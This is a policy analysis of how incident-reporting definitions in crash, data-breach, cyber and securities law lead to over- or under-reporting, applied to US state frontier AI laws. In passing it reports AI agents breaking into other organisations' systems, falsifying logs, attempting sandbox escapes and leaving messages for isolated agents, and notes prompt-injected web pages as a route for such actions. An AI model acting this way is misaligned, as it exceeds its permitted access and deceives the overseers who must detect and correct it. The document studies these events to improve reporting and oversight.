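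Carmakers still consider the order too broad. The Alliance argues that a small bump can easily cost more than $1,000 to repair on a car covered in sensors, so many trivial crashes will meet the threshold. It also points out that companies have to review every crash they hear about, including those they don't report. Between 2018 and 2022, they sent NHTSA an average of about 18,000 crash claims and notices a year under a separate rule. A clear definition makes each decision easier, but companies still have to check every crash.

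Under-reporting also occurs under the same order. Consumer Reports (2026) describes two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise driver-assistance system. Ford learned of one from a social media post two weeks later, and of the other after a month, when federal crash investigators contacted it. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not designed that programme to send it information about crashes. Consumer Reports wants any company that is technically able to detect crashes to be required to do so. NHTSA kept its definition, noting that it already covers information from any source.

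That answer doesn't cover information a company never receives. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer with advanced data links may report more crashes than one without them simply because it learns of more. Under the same definition, a robotaxi company can therefore end up reporting scratched bumpers while a carmaker is late to report a death.

Under California's law, an AI developer that doesn't monitor its agents closely has the same advantage as a carmaker that collects no crash data. A rule like NHTSA's, which accepts unverified allegations, would also have mattered in the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI declined to classify the event until it had finished investigating.

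An AI incident is often harder to identify than a collision, but a model's entry into another organisation's computers is nearly as concrete. A definition based on such facts would leave much less room for reporting too much as a precaution or interpreting the definition narrowly to avoid reporting.

NHTSA also had the advantage of starting with a low reporting threshold, because it could read the minor reports, learn which were useless and stop requiring them. California started with a high threshold, so its Office of Emergency Services will have few reports from which to learn what it is missing.

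The crash order is a poor model for reporting near misses, because NHTSA refused requests to include them, saying they would add to companies' work. That objection makes sense for cars, which avoid collisions constantly, but it is much weaker for frontier AI. Even 400 reports of lost control a year would be fewer than Waymo alone filed about its crashes in four cities in less than a year.

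## Evidence from data-breach and cyber-incident notification

The growth in automated driving hid any effect that NHTSA's higher damage threshold had on the number of crash reports. Laws on data breaches and cyberattacks offer more chances to look for such an effect, because lawmakers and regulators have raised and lowered the reporting thresholds several times. Comparing reports before and after each change is a rough natural experiment. The effect of the wording is hard to isolate, though, because the number of attacks, companies' awareness of the rules and the strictness of enforcement usually change too.

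### Europe's low threshold for personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since May 2018, sets two thresholds for reporting a breach of personal data. Article 33 requires an organisation to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. Article 34 requires it to tell the people affected as well, but only if the risk to them is likely to be high. A shop that emailed its customer list to the wrong supplier might therefore have to notify the authority but not the customers.

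Article 33 of the GDPR makes reporting the default in doubtful cases. If a thief takes an unencrypted laptop and nobody knows whether the thief opened the files, the organisation has to report the theft because it has no grounds for calling a risk unlikely. Organisations must also keep a record of every breach, including those they don't report, so a company that relabelled a breach, as Uber did, would have to falsify that record too.

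DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026) counted an average of 443 breach notifications a day across the European Economic Area and the UK in the year to 27 January 2026, or about 162,000 in total. The daily average was up 22% from 363 the year before.

Article 33 did not change during that time. DLA Piper, a law firm, says the cause is unclear and lists more cyberattacks, more news coverage and new laws with their own reporting duties as possible causes. A year earlier, the average had risen only from 335 to 363, and DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2025) offered a different explanation. It said organisations were growing wary of reporting because a notification can lead to investigations, fines and compensation claims. If reports can rise by a fifth under the same wording, a before-and-after count could easily miss a modest effect of new wording. The 22% is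 also uncertain because DLA Piper had to extrapolate from part of the year for the Netherlands and Germany, which supplied nearly half of the notifications.

The differences between countries are much larger than the differences between years.

| Country | Notifications per 100,000 people, year to 27 January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Netherlands | 223.79 |
| Denmark | 167.12 |
| Ireland | 112.86 |
| Germany | 40.97 |
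| UK | 15.49 |
| France | 13.65 |
| Italy | 4.04 |
| Romania | 1.37 |

All these countries apply the same text, except the UK, which has its own nearly identical version. If every country reported at the Dutch rate, the authorities would receive more than a million notifications a year, compared with about 7,000 at the Romanian rate.

Dutch organisations report 163 times as many breaches per person as Romanian ones, but the difference in actual breaches is surely smaller. Much of the gap probably comes from how well organisations know the rule and how they expect their authority to treat them. Dutch organisations may also hold more data, and authorities differ in how they record notifications.

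Fines do not explain the ranking in any simple way. Denmark's authority has to ask the courts to impose fines, yet Danish organisations report at the third-highest rate in the survey, after the Netherlands and Liechtenstein. Italy's authority has imposed about €277 million in fines, but Italian organisations report about a fortieth as often as Danish ones. A record of heavy fines can discourage reporting as well as encourage it.

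California, New York and Illinois will also share one definition of a critical safety incident. Their report totals may differ less than those of European countries, because mostly the same few developers will report to all three states.

### The proposal to raise Europe's threshold

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. Organisations would have to notify the authority only of breaches "likely to result in a high risk" (quoted in LexBlog, 2025), and would have 96 hours instead of 72 to do so. They would report through a single EU portal, using a common form.

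The regulators who read the notifications support the higher threshold and the longer deadline. According to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor backed both changes in a joint opinion on 10 February 2026, but opposed other parts of the Commission's package, including a new definition of personal data. DLA Piper describes the authorities as "inundated with notifications" and anxious to concentrate on serious incidents.

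This is better evidence of over-reporting than complaints from companies, which would save money under a higher threshold. But it does not show what share of the notifications is useless, as the FDA's audit did for drug trials. An understaffed authority would feel inundated even if most of the notifications were valuable.

The proposal would raise the level of risk that triggers notification and change the default from reporting to not reporting. In the stolen laptop example, the organisation would not have to report unless it had reason to think a high risk was likely, and it might have no such reason because it knew so little.

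The new threshold would also match the one for telling the people affected. At present, an organisation can notify the authority of a moderate risk without telling its customers, and the authority can order it to tell them if the risk is higher than the organisation judged. Under the proposal, an organisation that wrongly decided the risk was moderate would notify nobody, so the authority would have no report to check. An organisation that did report would usually have to warn its customers as well, which would give companies more reason to interpret "high risk" narrowly.

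The proposal is still going through the legislative process. The Council of the European Union (2026), which represents the member states, circulated a revised compromise text for a meeting on 27 May. The amendments were not yet law on 20 August, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* (2026).

If the proposal passes, it will be an unusually good natural experiment. The threshold would rise across the EU at once, while the UK could keep the old wording and serve as a comparison. Researchers could then account for a general rise in cyberattacks, which would affect both. Separating the effect of the higher threshold from those of the longer deadline and the new portal would be harder, since an easier form might increase reporting while the higher threshold reduced it.

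### High thresholds in network-security law

The EU's first directive on network and information systems (NIS), from 2016, set a much higher threshold. It required operators of essential services, such as power, water and transport, to report incidents with a significant impact on the continuity of those services. The UK implemented the directive in May 2018 through the NIS Regulations, which it kept after leaving the EU.

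A reporting rule based on continuity of service excludes many incidents. If an intruder spent a year inside a water company's network copying plans and passwords, the company would not have to report it as long as the water supply continued. The EU's AI Code of Practice avoids this gap for AI models by covering cybersecurity breaches directly.

Ali and Hicks (2026), in *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations*, used freedom-of-information requests to find out how many reports each British regulator received in 2024. The research received funding from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyberattacks.

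| Sector | Reports under the regulations | Cyber incidents among them | Further reports outside the regulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health, Scotland | 34 | 7 | None listed |
| Northern Ireland government | 33 | 8 | None listed |
| Transport, England and Wales | 11 | 3 | None listed |
| Water, England and Wales | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| Health, England and Wales | 6 | 5 | 48 |
| Digital service providers | 5 | 2 | 6 |
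| Digital infrastructure | 4 | 2 | None listed |
| Civil aviation | 1 | 0 | None listed |
| Energy, Great Britain | 0 | 0 | None listed |
| Water, Scotland | 0 | 0 | None listed |
| Total | 103 | 30 | 59 |

The NCSC handled 89 incidents it classed as significant or highly significant in the year to August 2024. Ali and Hicks compare this figure with the 30 reports made under the regulations and conclude that the regulations have limited effectiveness. The conclusion is plausible, but 30 out of 89 is not a reporting rate, because the NCSC's figure can include attacks on organisations that the regulations do not cover, and the two periods overlap by only eight months.

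The figure of 30 is also less reliable than it appears. Five of the Scottish health reports concerned a data breach at the same supplier. Another described an infected plugin that had added links to adult content and a cryptocurrency-mining program to a corporate website. That incident seems unlikely to have interrupted anyone's medical care.

The types of incident reported are better evidence of what the definition leaves out. All five cyberattacks reported in English health care involved ransomware, which locks an organisation's files so that attackers can demand payment. Ali and Hicks also examined public warnings from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and 36% of the attacks in them involved espionage. CISA chooses which attacks to publicise, so its warnings are not a representative sample. But the difference is what one would expect from a definition based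 on continuity, because spies try to avoid the interruptions to service that ransomware causes.

Many organisations reported more than they had to. Only six of the 54 reports to the health department met its thresholds, which include any additional death or casualty and a risk of clinical harm to more than 50 patients. The water inspectorate's five additional reports were all about cyber incidents. Three of the four digital infrastructure reports were voluntary too. A high threshold does not necessarily stop companies from reporting, although those that don't report may have the most to hide.

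### Why the UK lowered its thresholds

The UK government's 2022 *Second Post Implementation Review of the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018* recommended keeping the regulations and found that they had improved security, but said they were "not effective at capturing the right cyber incidents". The regulations' definition of an incident did not cover all cyber incidents, so the National Cyber Security Centre had limited information. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes the review as saying that the reporting thresholds "are too high".

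The review also found signs that organisations were reluctant to report because they feared fines, although reporting an incident is not in itself a reason for a penalty. A wider definition would not fix this kind of under-reporting. The evidence is thin, because only 14% of organisations responded to the government's surveys.

Regulators sometimes knew of specific incidents that their reporting rules didn't cover. Ofcom, the communications regulator, knew of several recent outages that fell below its reporting thresholds and that companies had not reported. It believed these outages could have had a significant impact on essential services, so it lowered the thresholds (Wiggin's *Ofcom lowers thresholds for reporting Network and Information Systems incidents*). This is stronger evidence of a coverage gap than a low number of reports, because Ofcom could check specific outages it wanted reported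 against the rule.

A reporting threshold can be wrong for reasons unrelated to how serious an incident is. EU rules set several tests for when digital service providers, such as cloud companies, had to report an incident. One was whether the service had been unavailable for more than five million user-hours across the EU (Taylor Wessing, 2021). An outage that cut off five million people for slightly over an hour would qualify. After the UK left the EU, its government objected that this figure suited a market of 28 countries and was too high for one.

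Since 12 January 2022, the UK threshold has been 750,000 user-hours, counting only UK users, according to DAC Beachcroft. That is 15% of the old threshold, and the UK had about 13% of the population of the 28 countries the old one covered. The amendment therefore adjusted the threshold for a smaller country and did little to make less serious incidents reportable. Two years later, the regulator still received only five qualifying reports from digital service providers in a year.

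American states that copy a threshold from one another could end up with one that doesn't suit their size. California, New York and Illinois use the same threshold for a catastrophe, although they differ greatly in size. The difference matters little if the harm can happen anywhere in the world, but it matters much more if a state mainly wants to know about danger to its own residents.

Lawmakers have since widened the definition and lowered the numerical thresholds. The EU's second directive on network and information security, NIS2, which member states had to apply from October 2024, covers incidents that are "capable of causing" severe disruption or financial loss, even if they have not yet done so. If engineers expelled an intruder who was about to shut down a power station, the operator might now have to report the intrusion.

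Pinsent Masons' *Incident reporting changes planned in UK cyber law reform* describes UK plans to expand the types of incident that organisations must report. In a government consultation, 68% of respondents supported changing the reporting rules. Ali and Hicks add that in 2025 the government announced a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to extend the requirements.

It will be difficult to tell how much the new wording achieves, because NIS2 also covers more kinds of organisation, so reports would rise even if the definition had stayed the same. Reports can also increase for other reasons. Britain's transport department had received no reports under the regulations in three years, only nine voluntary ones, according to Tech Monitor's *Cyber incident reporting rules aren't working*. In 2024, transport operators in England and Wales made 11 reports. More attacks, better knowledge of the duty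 or a change in the regulator's guidance could each have contributed to the increase.

### How the American health-data rule changed the default

In August 2009, the US Department of Health and Human Services issued an interim rule on when hospitals, insurers and other holders of medical records had to report a leak. An improper use or disclosure of patients' information counted as a breach only if it posed a "significant risk of financial, reputational, or other harm to the individual". The organisation judged this risk itself and did not have to notify anyone if it decided the risk was not significant.

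The final rule, published in January 2013, abolished this test. It presumes that an improper disclosure is a breach unless the organisation can demonstrate a low probability that the information has been compromised. In making that case, the organisation has to consider at least

- what the information was, and how easily someone could identify the patients from it
- who used or received it
- whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it
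- how far the organisation has reduced the risk.

Suppose a clinic emails test results to the wrong address and the recipient never replies. Under the 2009 rule, the clinic could reason that a significant risk of harm was unlikely because most strangers would ignore the message. Since 2013, it has needed evidence that nobody compromised the results, which the lack of a reply does not provide.

The change matters most when facts are missing. Suppose there are 100 improper disclosures, of which 20 clearly threaten the patients, 30 are clearly harmless and 50 are impossible to judge. Organisations that followed each rule honestly, and applied its default to the cases they could not judge, would report 20 disclosures under the first rule and 70 under the second. The disclosures are equally dangerous under both rules, so the extra 50 reports come entirely from the change in the default.

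The department explained in 2013 that some organisations had read the old test as setting a much higher threshold than the department had intended. This is direct evidence that vague harm-based wording encourages narrow readings, although the department was also justifying its own amendment.

Comparing yearly totals could not isolate the effect of the new presumption. The final rule also made hospitals' contractors directly responsible for following parts of the privacy rules and strengthened the penalties, and hospitals were moving to electronic records, which hackers can steal in bulk. A better test would compare reports of misdirected emails and lost files, where the facts are often unclear, with reports of confirmed thefts of sensitive records, which both rules covered. If the presumption had an effect, reports of the unclear cases should have risen faster than reports of confirmed thefts.

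The rule limits the burden of the extra reports by making the deadline, but not the duty to report, depend on the size of the breach. An organisation must report a breach that affects 500 or more people within 60 days of discovery. It can report smaller breaches to the department together, within 60 days of the end of the calendar year.

SB 53's deception clause has the opposite default, so a developer that cannot tell how dangerous an event was does not have to report it. Under a presumption like the 2013 rule's, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face breach unless it could show that the risk was low, and its unfinished investigation would not have justified waiting.

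### Immaterial incidents in a category for material ones

In July 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule requiring listed companies to disclose "material" cybersecurity incidents to investors. Broadly, information is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. A company must disclose an incident under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, a public form for major corporate news, within four business days of deciding that it is material. The requirement took effect on 18 December 2023.

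Companies soon began using Item 1.05 for incidents that they did not consider material. SEC staff wrote to some of them to ask why they had used it for an incident they said had no material impact. According to NYU's *An Update on SEC Cybersecurity Reporting*, some conceded that they might have misread the rule, while others argued that an incident can be material even if its effect on the business is not. Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025), a law firm's review of the first year, found that few companies filing under the item had identified a material impact.

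On 21 May 2024, Erik Gerding, the director of the SEC division that oversees company disclosures, encouraged companies to use Item 1.05 of Form 8-K only for cybersecurity incidents they had determined to be material. *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents Determined To Be Material and Other Cybersecurity Incidents* (Gerding, 2024) suggested that they disclose immaterial incidents, and those whose materiality they had not yet determined, under a different item, such as Item 8.01, which covers other events. Gerding was concerned that investors would otherwise mistake minor incidents for serious ones, and serious ones for minor ones. He did not want to discourage voluntary disclosure, and the statement had no legal force.

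Companies responded quickly. A law firm's count in *Cyber Incidents* (2024) shows that 17 had used Item 1.05 by 22 May 2024. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (2025) found 36 by 12 November 2025. Compliance Hub (2026), citing a later Debevoise count, gives only 29 by May 2026, so the counts must use different criteria. Debevoise found that six companies used Item 8.01 for cyber incidents in 2024 before the statement and 28 after it. Compliance Hub puts the total at 50 by May 2026. These figures imply the following monthly rates.

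| Period | New companies a month, Item 1.05 | New companies a month, Item 8.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the statement | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| Rest of 2024 | 0.5 to 1.1, averaged over the whole period after the statement | 3.8 |
| January 2025 to May 2026 | Same average | 1.0 |

In the months after the statement, companies' use of the mandatory item fell by at least two-thirds, while their use of the voluntary one roughly tripled. Between four and five companies a month used one item or the other, about the same as before. Companies seem to have moved their doubtful disclosures to the voluntary item rather than withholding them.

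This is the clearest of the natural experiments because the rule and its penalties stayed the same, and a sudden fall in cyberattacks would not explain why one kind of filing rose as the other fell. The numbers are small, though, and come from several sources. The experiment also doesn't show why companies had used the wrong item. Companies that had misread the rule would have switched to Item 8.01 once Gerding explained it, but so would companies that had filed defensively, because an Item 8.01 filing also protects them from accusations of hiding an incident.

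The later slowdown in voluntary filings is harder to interpret. The statement had been in place for months by then, so changes in enforcement or in companies' habits are more likely causes. Compliance Hub also reports that most incidents companies first disclosed voluntarily were never found to be material. The doubtful cases were therefore mostly minor in the companies' own judgement, which outsiders would most want to check.

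Item 8.01 lets a company disclose an event without conceding that the law required it to. California has no similar category for doubtful incidents involving frontier models. Developers must explain on its form why an event qualifies, so a developer that was unsure would have to argue that the law covered the event in order to report it.

### The unfinished rule for critical infrastructure

The United States is also preparing a much broader duty to report cyberattacks. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022 and left CISA to define which incidents count. Organisations would have 72 hours to report a qualifying incident after they reasonably believe it has occurred, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment after making it.

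CISA's proposal, published in April 2024, would cover an estimated 316,244 organisations, according to PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure* (2026). Most of the proposed criteria for reporting require serious effects, such as a substantial loss of data or disruption of the business. But one covers unauthorised access through a compromised supplier, with no minimum level of damage. If hackers broke into a widely used cloud service, thousands of its customers might each have to report the same attack.

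Mondaq's *CISA reopens comment opportunity on cyber incident reporting requirements* (2026) summarises commenters' objections, including a fear that the definition would flood CISA with reports about minor incidents. If one in ten covered organisations reported once a year, CISA alone would receive about 87 reports a day, a fifth of what Europe's data protection authorities together receive under the GDPR. The commenters had an interest in a narrower rule, since they would have to write the reports.

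CISA missed its October 2025 legal deadline to finish the rule. It then planned public meetings for March and April 2026, but postponed them because of a partial government shutdown. The final version went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

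*Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, a law firm's notice from 6 October, notes that the draft is not public and that nobody outside the government knows how much CISA has changed it. The prediction that the rule would produce too many reports therefore remains untested. If CISA has narrowed the definition and no needless reports arrive, that will not show that critics of the original wording were wrong. Researchers will also have no baseline for judging how many incidents the new wording leaves out, because no earlier mandatory system covered all these organisations.

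## Ways to write a definition that reduces both errors

Four years after Congress passed CIRCIA, companies still do not know which cyberattacks they will have to report. Legislators who want to revise the AI laws more quickly than that can draw on several proposals. Some would change which events count as incidents, and others would make reporting cheaper or less risky.

### Near misses

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the think tank GovAI, recommends that mandatory reporting laws cover near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Regulators would then learn of some dangers before anyone was injured, which would close much of the coverage gap in SB 53. But they would also receive reports about many events that were never likely to hurt anyone.

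A near-miss rule has to specify what nearly happened. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* counts events as near misses if they "could have but did not ultimately result in harm". Applying that test to an AI agent takes a lot of guesswork, because the harm depends on what the agent would have done next.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026), voluntary federal guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, uses a test that is easier to apply. It calls an agent's significant uninstructed actions against its operator's controls a "control incident", and defines a near miss as an event that created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. An engineer can usually tell whether an agent nearly got out of its sandbox, even if nobody can say whether it would then have injured someone.

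The guidance does not treat an action as uninstructed if an adversary directed it, for example by hiding commands in a web page that the agent reads. This would exclude most attempts by users to persuade a chatbot to ignore its safeguards, which could have flooded New York with reports under its original definition. But it also gives companies a new way to narrow the definition. If an agent had read a suspicious page shortly before a break-in, its developer could claim that the page had directed the break-in.

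The number of near misses could be large. If one in every 1,000 of the 141,000 test logs that Anthropic searched had contained a blocked escape, the company would have had 141 near misses to report along with its three break-ins. Hoefer argues that such reports are valuable in bulk because they can show which safeguards repeatedly come close to failing. This supports collecting the reports, but not necessarily one at a time.

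GovAI would also require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and would specify what data developers must preserve. A company would then gain less by ending its own inquiry early, because someone else could examine the logs. Three people spent six days at OpenAI on the limited outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach, so a state could investigate a few events a year this way, but not every blocked escape.

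### Named events that need no injury

Arnold and Llerena would require reports of model theft and loss of control even when no harm follows. For theft, the developer would need to establish only that someone had taken the model's weights. It would not have to estimate the risk or trace an injury, so the rule would cover more incidents without encouraging many doubtful reports. Loss of control would still need a clear definition.

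A list of named events covers only the dangers its drafters thought of. Arnold and Llerena therefore want deception or loss of control to be enough to trigger a report, but they also want a category for other information likely to change the public's understanding of risk. They think a wide category is reasonable as long as the report is short, and would keep today's narrow categories for more demanding disclosures. The added category would bring back some of the vagueness that a list of named events avoids.

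On 21 August 2026, OpenAI proposed its own named event when it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* quotes the company's definition, which covers "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

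The monitoring duty may be more valuable than the definition, because it would stop developers from avoiding reports by not looking for incidents.

OpenAI's wording would cover the Hugging Face breach and probably the break-ins by Anthropic's and Google's models. It would leave out the visa applications and the false police tip, because in those cases a model used channels open to the public. The wording is also too broad. Read literally, it would count every successful hacking test that developers run as an incident, because a model that hacks its target inside a sandbox has shown conduct that "could" bypass somebody's security. Limiting the definition to uninstructed conduct, as the federal guidance does, would exclude these tests.

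Critics have mostly questioned OpenAI's motives. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Fortune that expensive requirements could become a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller rivals if they eventually applied to more companies, though he accepted that the protections might be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*). His objection is weaker if the new duties apply only to large developers, as SB 53's heavier duties do now. According to The Next Web, a Business Insider journalist made the more cynical point that OpenAI gets to advertise how good its unreleased models are at hacking. The proposed duty could still be a good one even if both criticisms are fair.

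### Six events under five definitions

The table applies five definitions to six invented events, all involving models that the laws cover. The RAISE Act column uses the text that New York's legislature passed in June 2025. The OpenAI column uses only OpenAI's proposed wording and assumes that developers would have to report whatever their monitoring found. The last column assumes a law requiring reports of everything that counts as a control incident or a near miss under the federal guidance.

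In these examples, a human stole the weights, and an agent caused the outage by mistake while doing work its operator had authorised. Only the agent that falsified its logs deceived its developer.

| Event | SB 53 | Original RAISE Act | EU definition | OpenAI's proposal | Near-miss rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights, no injury | Not: requires death or bodily injury | Reportable: theft is listed, and a thief can remove safeguards | Not: none of the four harms has happened, though the voluntary Code asks for a report | Not: the thief misbehaved, not the model | Not: no agent acted |
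| Agent enters a third party's systems during testing | Not: no injury and no deception | Arguable: listed, but must show an increased risk of critical harm | Arguable: copying data might be serious harm to property | Reportable: the case it was written for | Reportable: the agent broke the limits of its test |
| One person injured after loss of control | Reportable: any bodily injury is enough | Arguable: one injury is not critical harm, so it must show an increased risk | Arguable: the harm to health must be serious | Not: the wording concerns security, not injury | Reportable: the agent escaped its operator's limits |
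| Blocked escape attempt | Not: no injury and no deception | Arguable: the controls worked, so the company could deny any increased risk | Not: no harm | Arguable: "could" might include a failed attempt | Reportable: a near miss |
| Falsified logs found in routine use | Arguable: deceptive, but may not show a materially increased risk | Arguable: must show an increased risk | Not: no harm | Not: no third party is involved | Reportable: a control incident if significant, otherwise a near miss |
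| $2 billion outage | Not: an honest mistake is not a listed route to catastrophe | Arguable: large enough, but may not amount to a serious crime | Arguable: service came back, and lost business may not be harm to property | Not: no confidential information is involved | Not: the agent stayed within its task |

The original RAISE Act might have covered all six events in the table, but whether it applies is clear for only one. For the other five, the company would have had to decide how much doubt it could tolerate, and such decisions lead to both defensive reporting and strategic narrowing. The near-miss rule is clear in all six cases, though it excludes the theft and the outage.

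A law that combined the near-miss rule with a named category for stolen weights would make five of the six events reportable. The outage caused the largest loss in the table, but no definition clearly covers it. A law would need a category based on financial loss, regardless of how the model behaved, to cover it.

The Hugging Face breach combined the break-in with falsified logs. Anthropic's break-ins involved no known deception, so SB 53 excludes them much more clearly.

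### Short first notices and periodic summaries

Arnold and Llerena suggest that the law could require only a simple notice at first when a full report would distract a company from stopping an incident. The full report would follow once the incident was over or when officials asked for it. The notice could state something staff already knew, such as that an agent had entered another company's systems. This would reduce late reporting and prevent companies from using an unfinished investigation as a reason for silence.

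A two-stage report helps only if the definition depends on facts that a company can establish early. New York already lets developers send a fuller report later, but its definition still depends on whether an event shows a "materially increased" risk, which OpenAI could not have determined in July.

Making notices cheaper may also lead companies to send more needless ones. With a $1 million penalty and a 30% chance of discovery, a company would benefit from sending a $10,000 notice even for an event with a 4% chance of meeting the definition. In practice, a shorter form would save less than this example assumes, because it does little to reduce the other costs of reporting, such as those from publicity.

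*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and recommends infrastructure that would make reporting less burdensome. It also calls for reports from the whole supply chain. If a business downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers, the developer cannot see what goes wrong, so only the business can report it. Supply-chain reporting would fill this gap, but several companies might then report the same incident, as carmakers did before NHTSA decided that one report was usually enough.

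Arnold and Llerena favour periodic reports for minor events. Anthropic could report its 141 hypothetical blocked escapes in four quarterly tables, along with the number of tests, so that officials could calculate a rate. Companies could also anonymise and aggregate the entries to avoid punishing a developer for finding its own problems. METR, the evaluation organisation, has argued that periodic reporting also removes the pressure to rush assessments just before a model's release.

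However, the company would have to decide which events were minor, and could delay reporting an embarrassing one by putting it in the summary. A break-in on 1 July that was left for the summary would not reach officials until October. Arnold and Llerena think that many events, including ones like the Hugging Face breach, could wait longer than the current deadlines allow. That seems reasonable for blocked escapes, which have no victim, but not for a break-in with an outside victim, who may need to know quickly whose agent is responsible.

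### Safe harbours for candid reports

A safe harbour limits what the authorities can do to a company that reports promptly and honestly. GovAI recommends pilot schemes to encourage early candour. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* had already suggested shielding companies from legal liability arising from taking part in a reporting system. It also proposed that developers in a voluntary scheme pay a deposit and get it back in stages for participating in good faith.

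The argument for legally protecting incident reports is that the most useful ones also create the most legal risk for the companies that write them. Hoefer points out that a candid report may describe what failed, what engineers knew at the time and when the company discovered the problem. A plaintiff or prosecutor would want that information.

In the earlier example, a company stopped reporting because a report could also expose it to a fine for violating its own safety framework. If a safe harbour protected it from that fine, the company would report any event with more than a one-in-three chance of being covered by the definition.

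The main objection to a safe harbour for incident reports is that companies could escape responsibility for carelessness. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee in September 2026 that the "best way to guarantee safety" is to hold AI creators liable for what they build (FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (2026)). A narrow safe harbour could answer much of this objection. Officials would promise not to use the report itself as evidence, but they could still prove a violation from other sources, and the company would still have to pay for any harm.

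Companies might also file every doubtful event to gain protection, which would increase over-reporting. A promise from California would not bind the European Commission or stop private lawsuits in other states.

### How US aviation protects people who report

American aviation has combined confidentiality with limited immunity since 1976. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

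The Federal Aviation Administration set up a programme to collect reports of near misses, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which cannot punish pilots, therefore took over collecting the reports through the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other worker sends NASA an account of an unsafe event. The report is voluntary, and there is no threshold of harm.
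2. NASA stamps the part of the form that carries the person's name and sends it back as proof of filing.
3. Analysts may phone the person with questions. They then remove identifying details before the account goes into a public database.
4. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source and takes action, the person can produce the stamped slip to avoid a penalty.

Confidentiality and immunity are separate protections. An FAA regulation forbids the agency to use these reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents and crimes, which the programme excludes. Immunity covers only the penalty, so the FAA can still record that the person broke a rule. To qualify, the person must have reported the violation within 10 days of the event or of becoming aware of it, and the FAA must not have found that they committed another violation in the previous five years. The violation must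 have been inadvertent and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.

These limits make it hard to use the system to get out of serious trouble. A pilot who deliberately flies too low gains nothing by reporting it, and a repeat offender soon loses protection.

When reporting is voluntary, vague wording has little effect on whether people report, because nobody has to decide whether an event meets a legal definition. NASA receives roughly 100,000 voluntary reports a year and has analysts to screen them. But these reports cannot be used to measure how common an event is, because the number of reports depends on who chooses to file.

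The system works alongside mandatory reporting of accidents. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) recommends similarly combining mandatory and voluntary reports for AI. A law could require reports of stolen model weights and break-ins, and offer a protected voluntary channel for events whose status is unclear. US securities regulators take a similar approach when they encourage companies to use a voluntary item for doubtful cyber disclosures.

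### Why anonymity is harder with five companies

The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, so a reader can learn very little from an account of a confused landing about who wrote it, but California's law covers perhaps five large developers. If an official removed OpenAI's name from a report that an unreleased model had broken into a model-sharing platform to steal test answers, anyone who followed AI would still know whose model it was.

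Even a bare count can help a company work out which rival reported an incident. If a summary shows that two of the five companies each reported a stolen model, each of those two would know that one of its four rivals had also reported one, and could probably find out which from former employees or customers.

The companies also have more to lose to competitors than pilots do, because a detailed report could reveal how they train their agents or how capable their unreleased models are. They already share some information privately under an agreement described by Future of Life Institute (2025), which covers security flaws, threats to models and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The companies in the agreement include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Details of how it works are unclear, according to the same source, and because the agreement is private, it does not inform a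 regulator.

An authority could publish the technical lesson from an incident without describing the incident. For example, it could warn every developer to check whether isolated agents can leave messages for one another, without saying where this had happened. Delaying publication and grouping several incidents would also help, but would make the warning less timely.

Legal protection doesn't have this problem, because a promise not to use a report in enforcement works as well for five companies as for 50,000. An AI version of the aviation system would therefore have to depend more on immunity and less on anonymity. That makes it more important to decide which violations a company can excuse by reporting them.

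### The new federal process

The federal government has been building its own reporting system since October 2026. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials, told AI companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour by their products. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the task force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Hoefer says the task force then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents.

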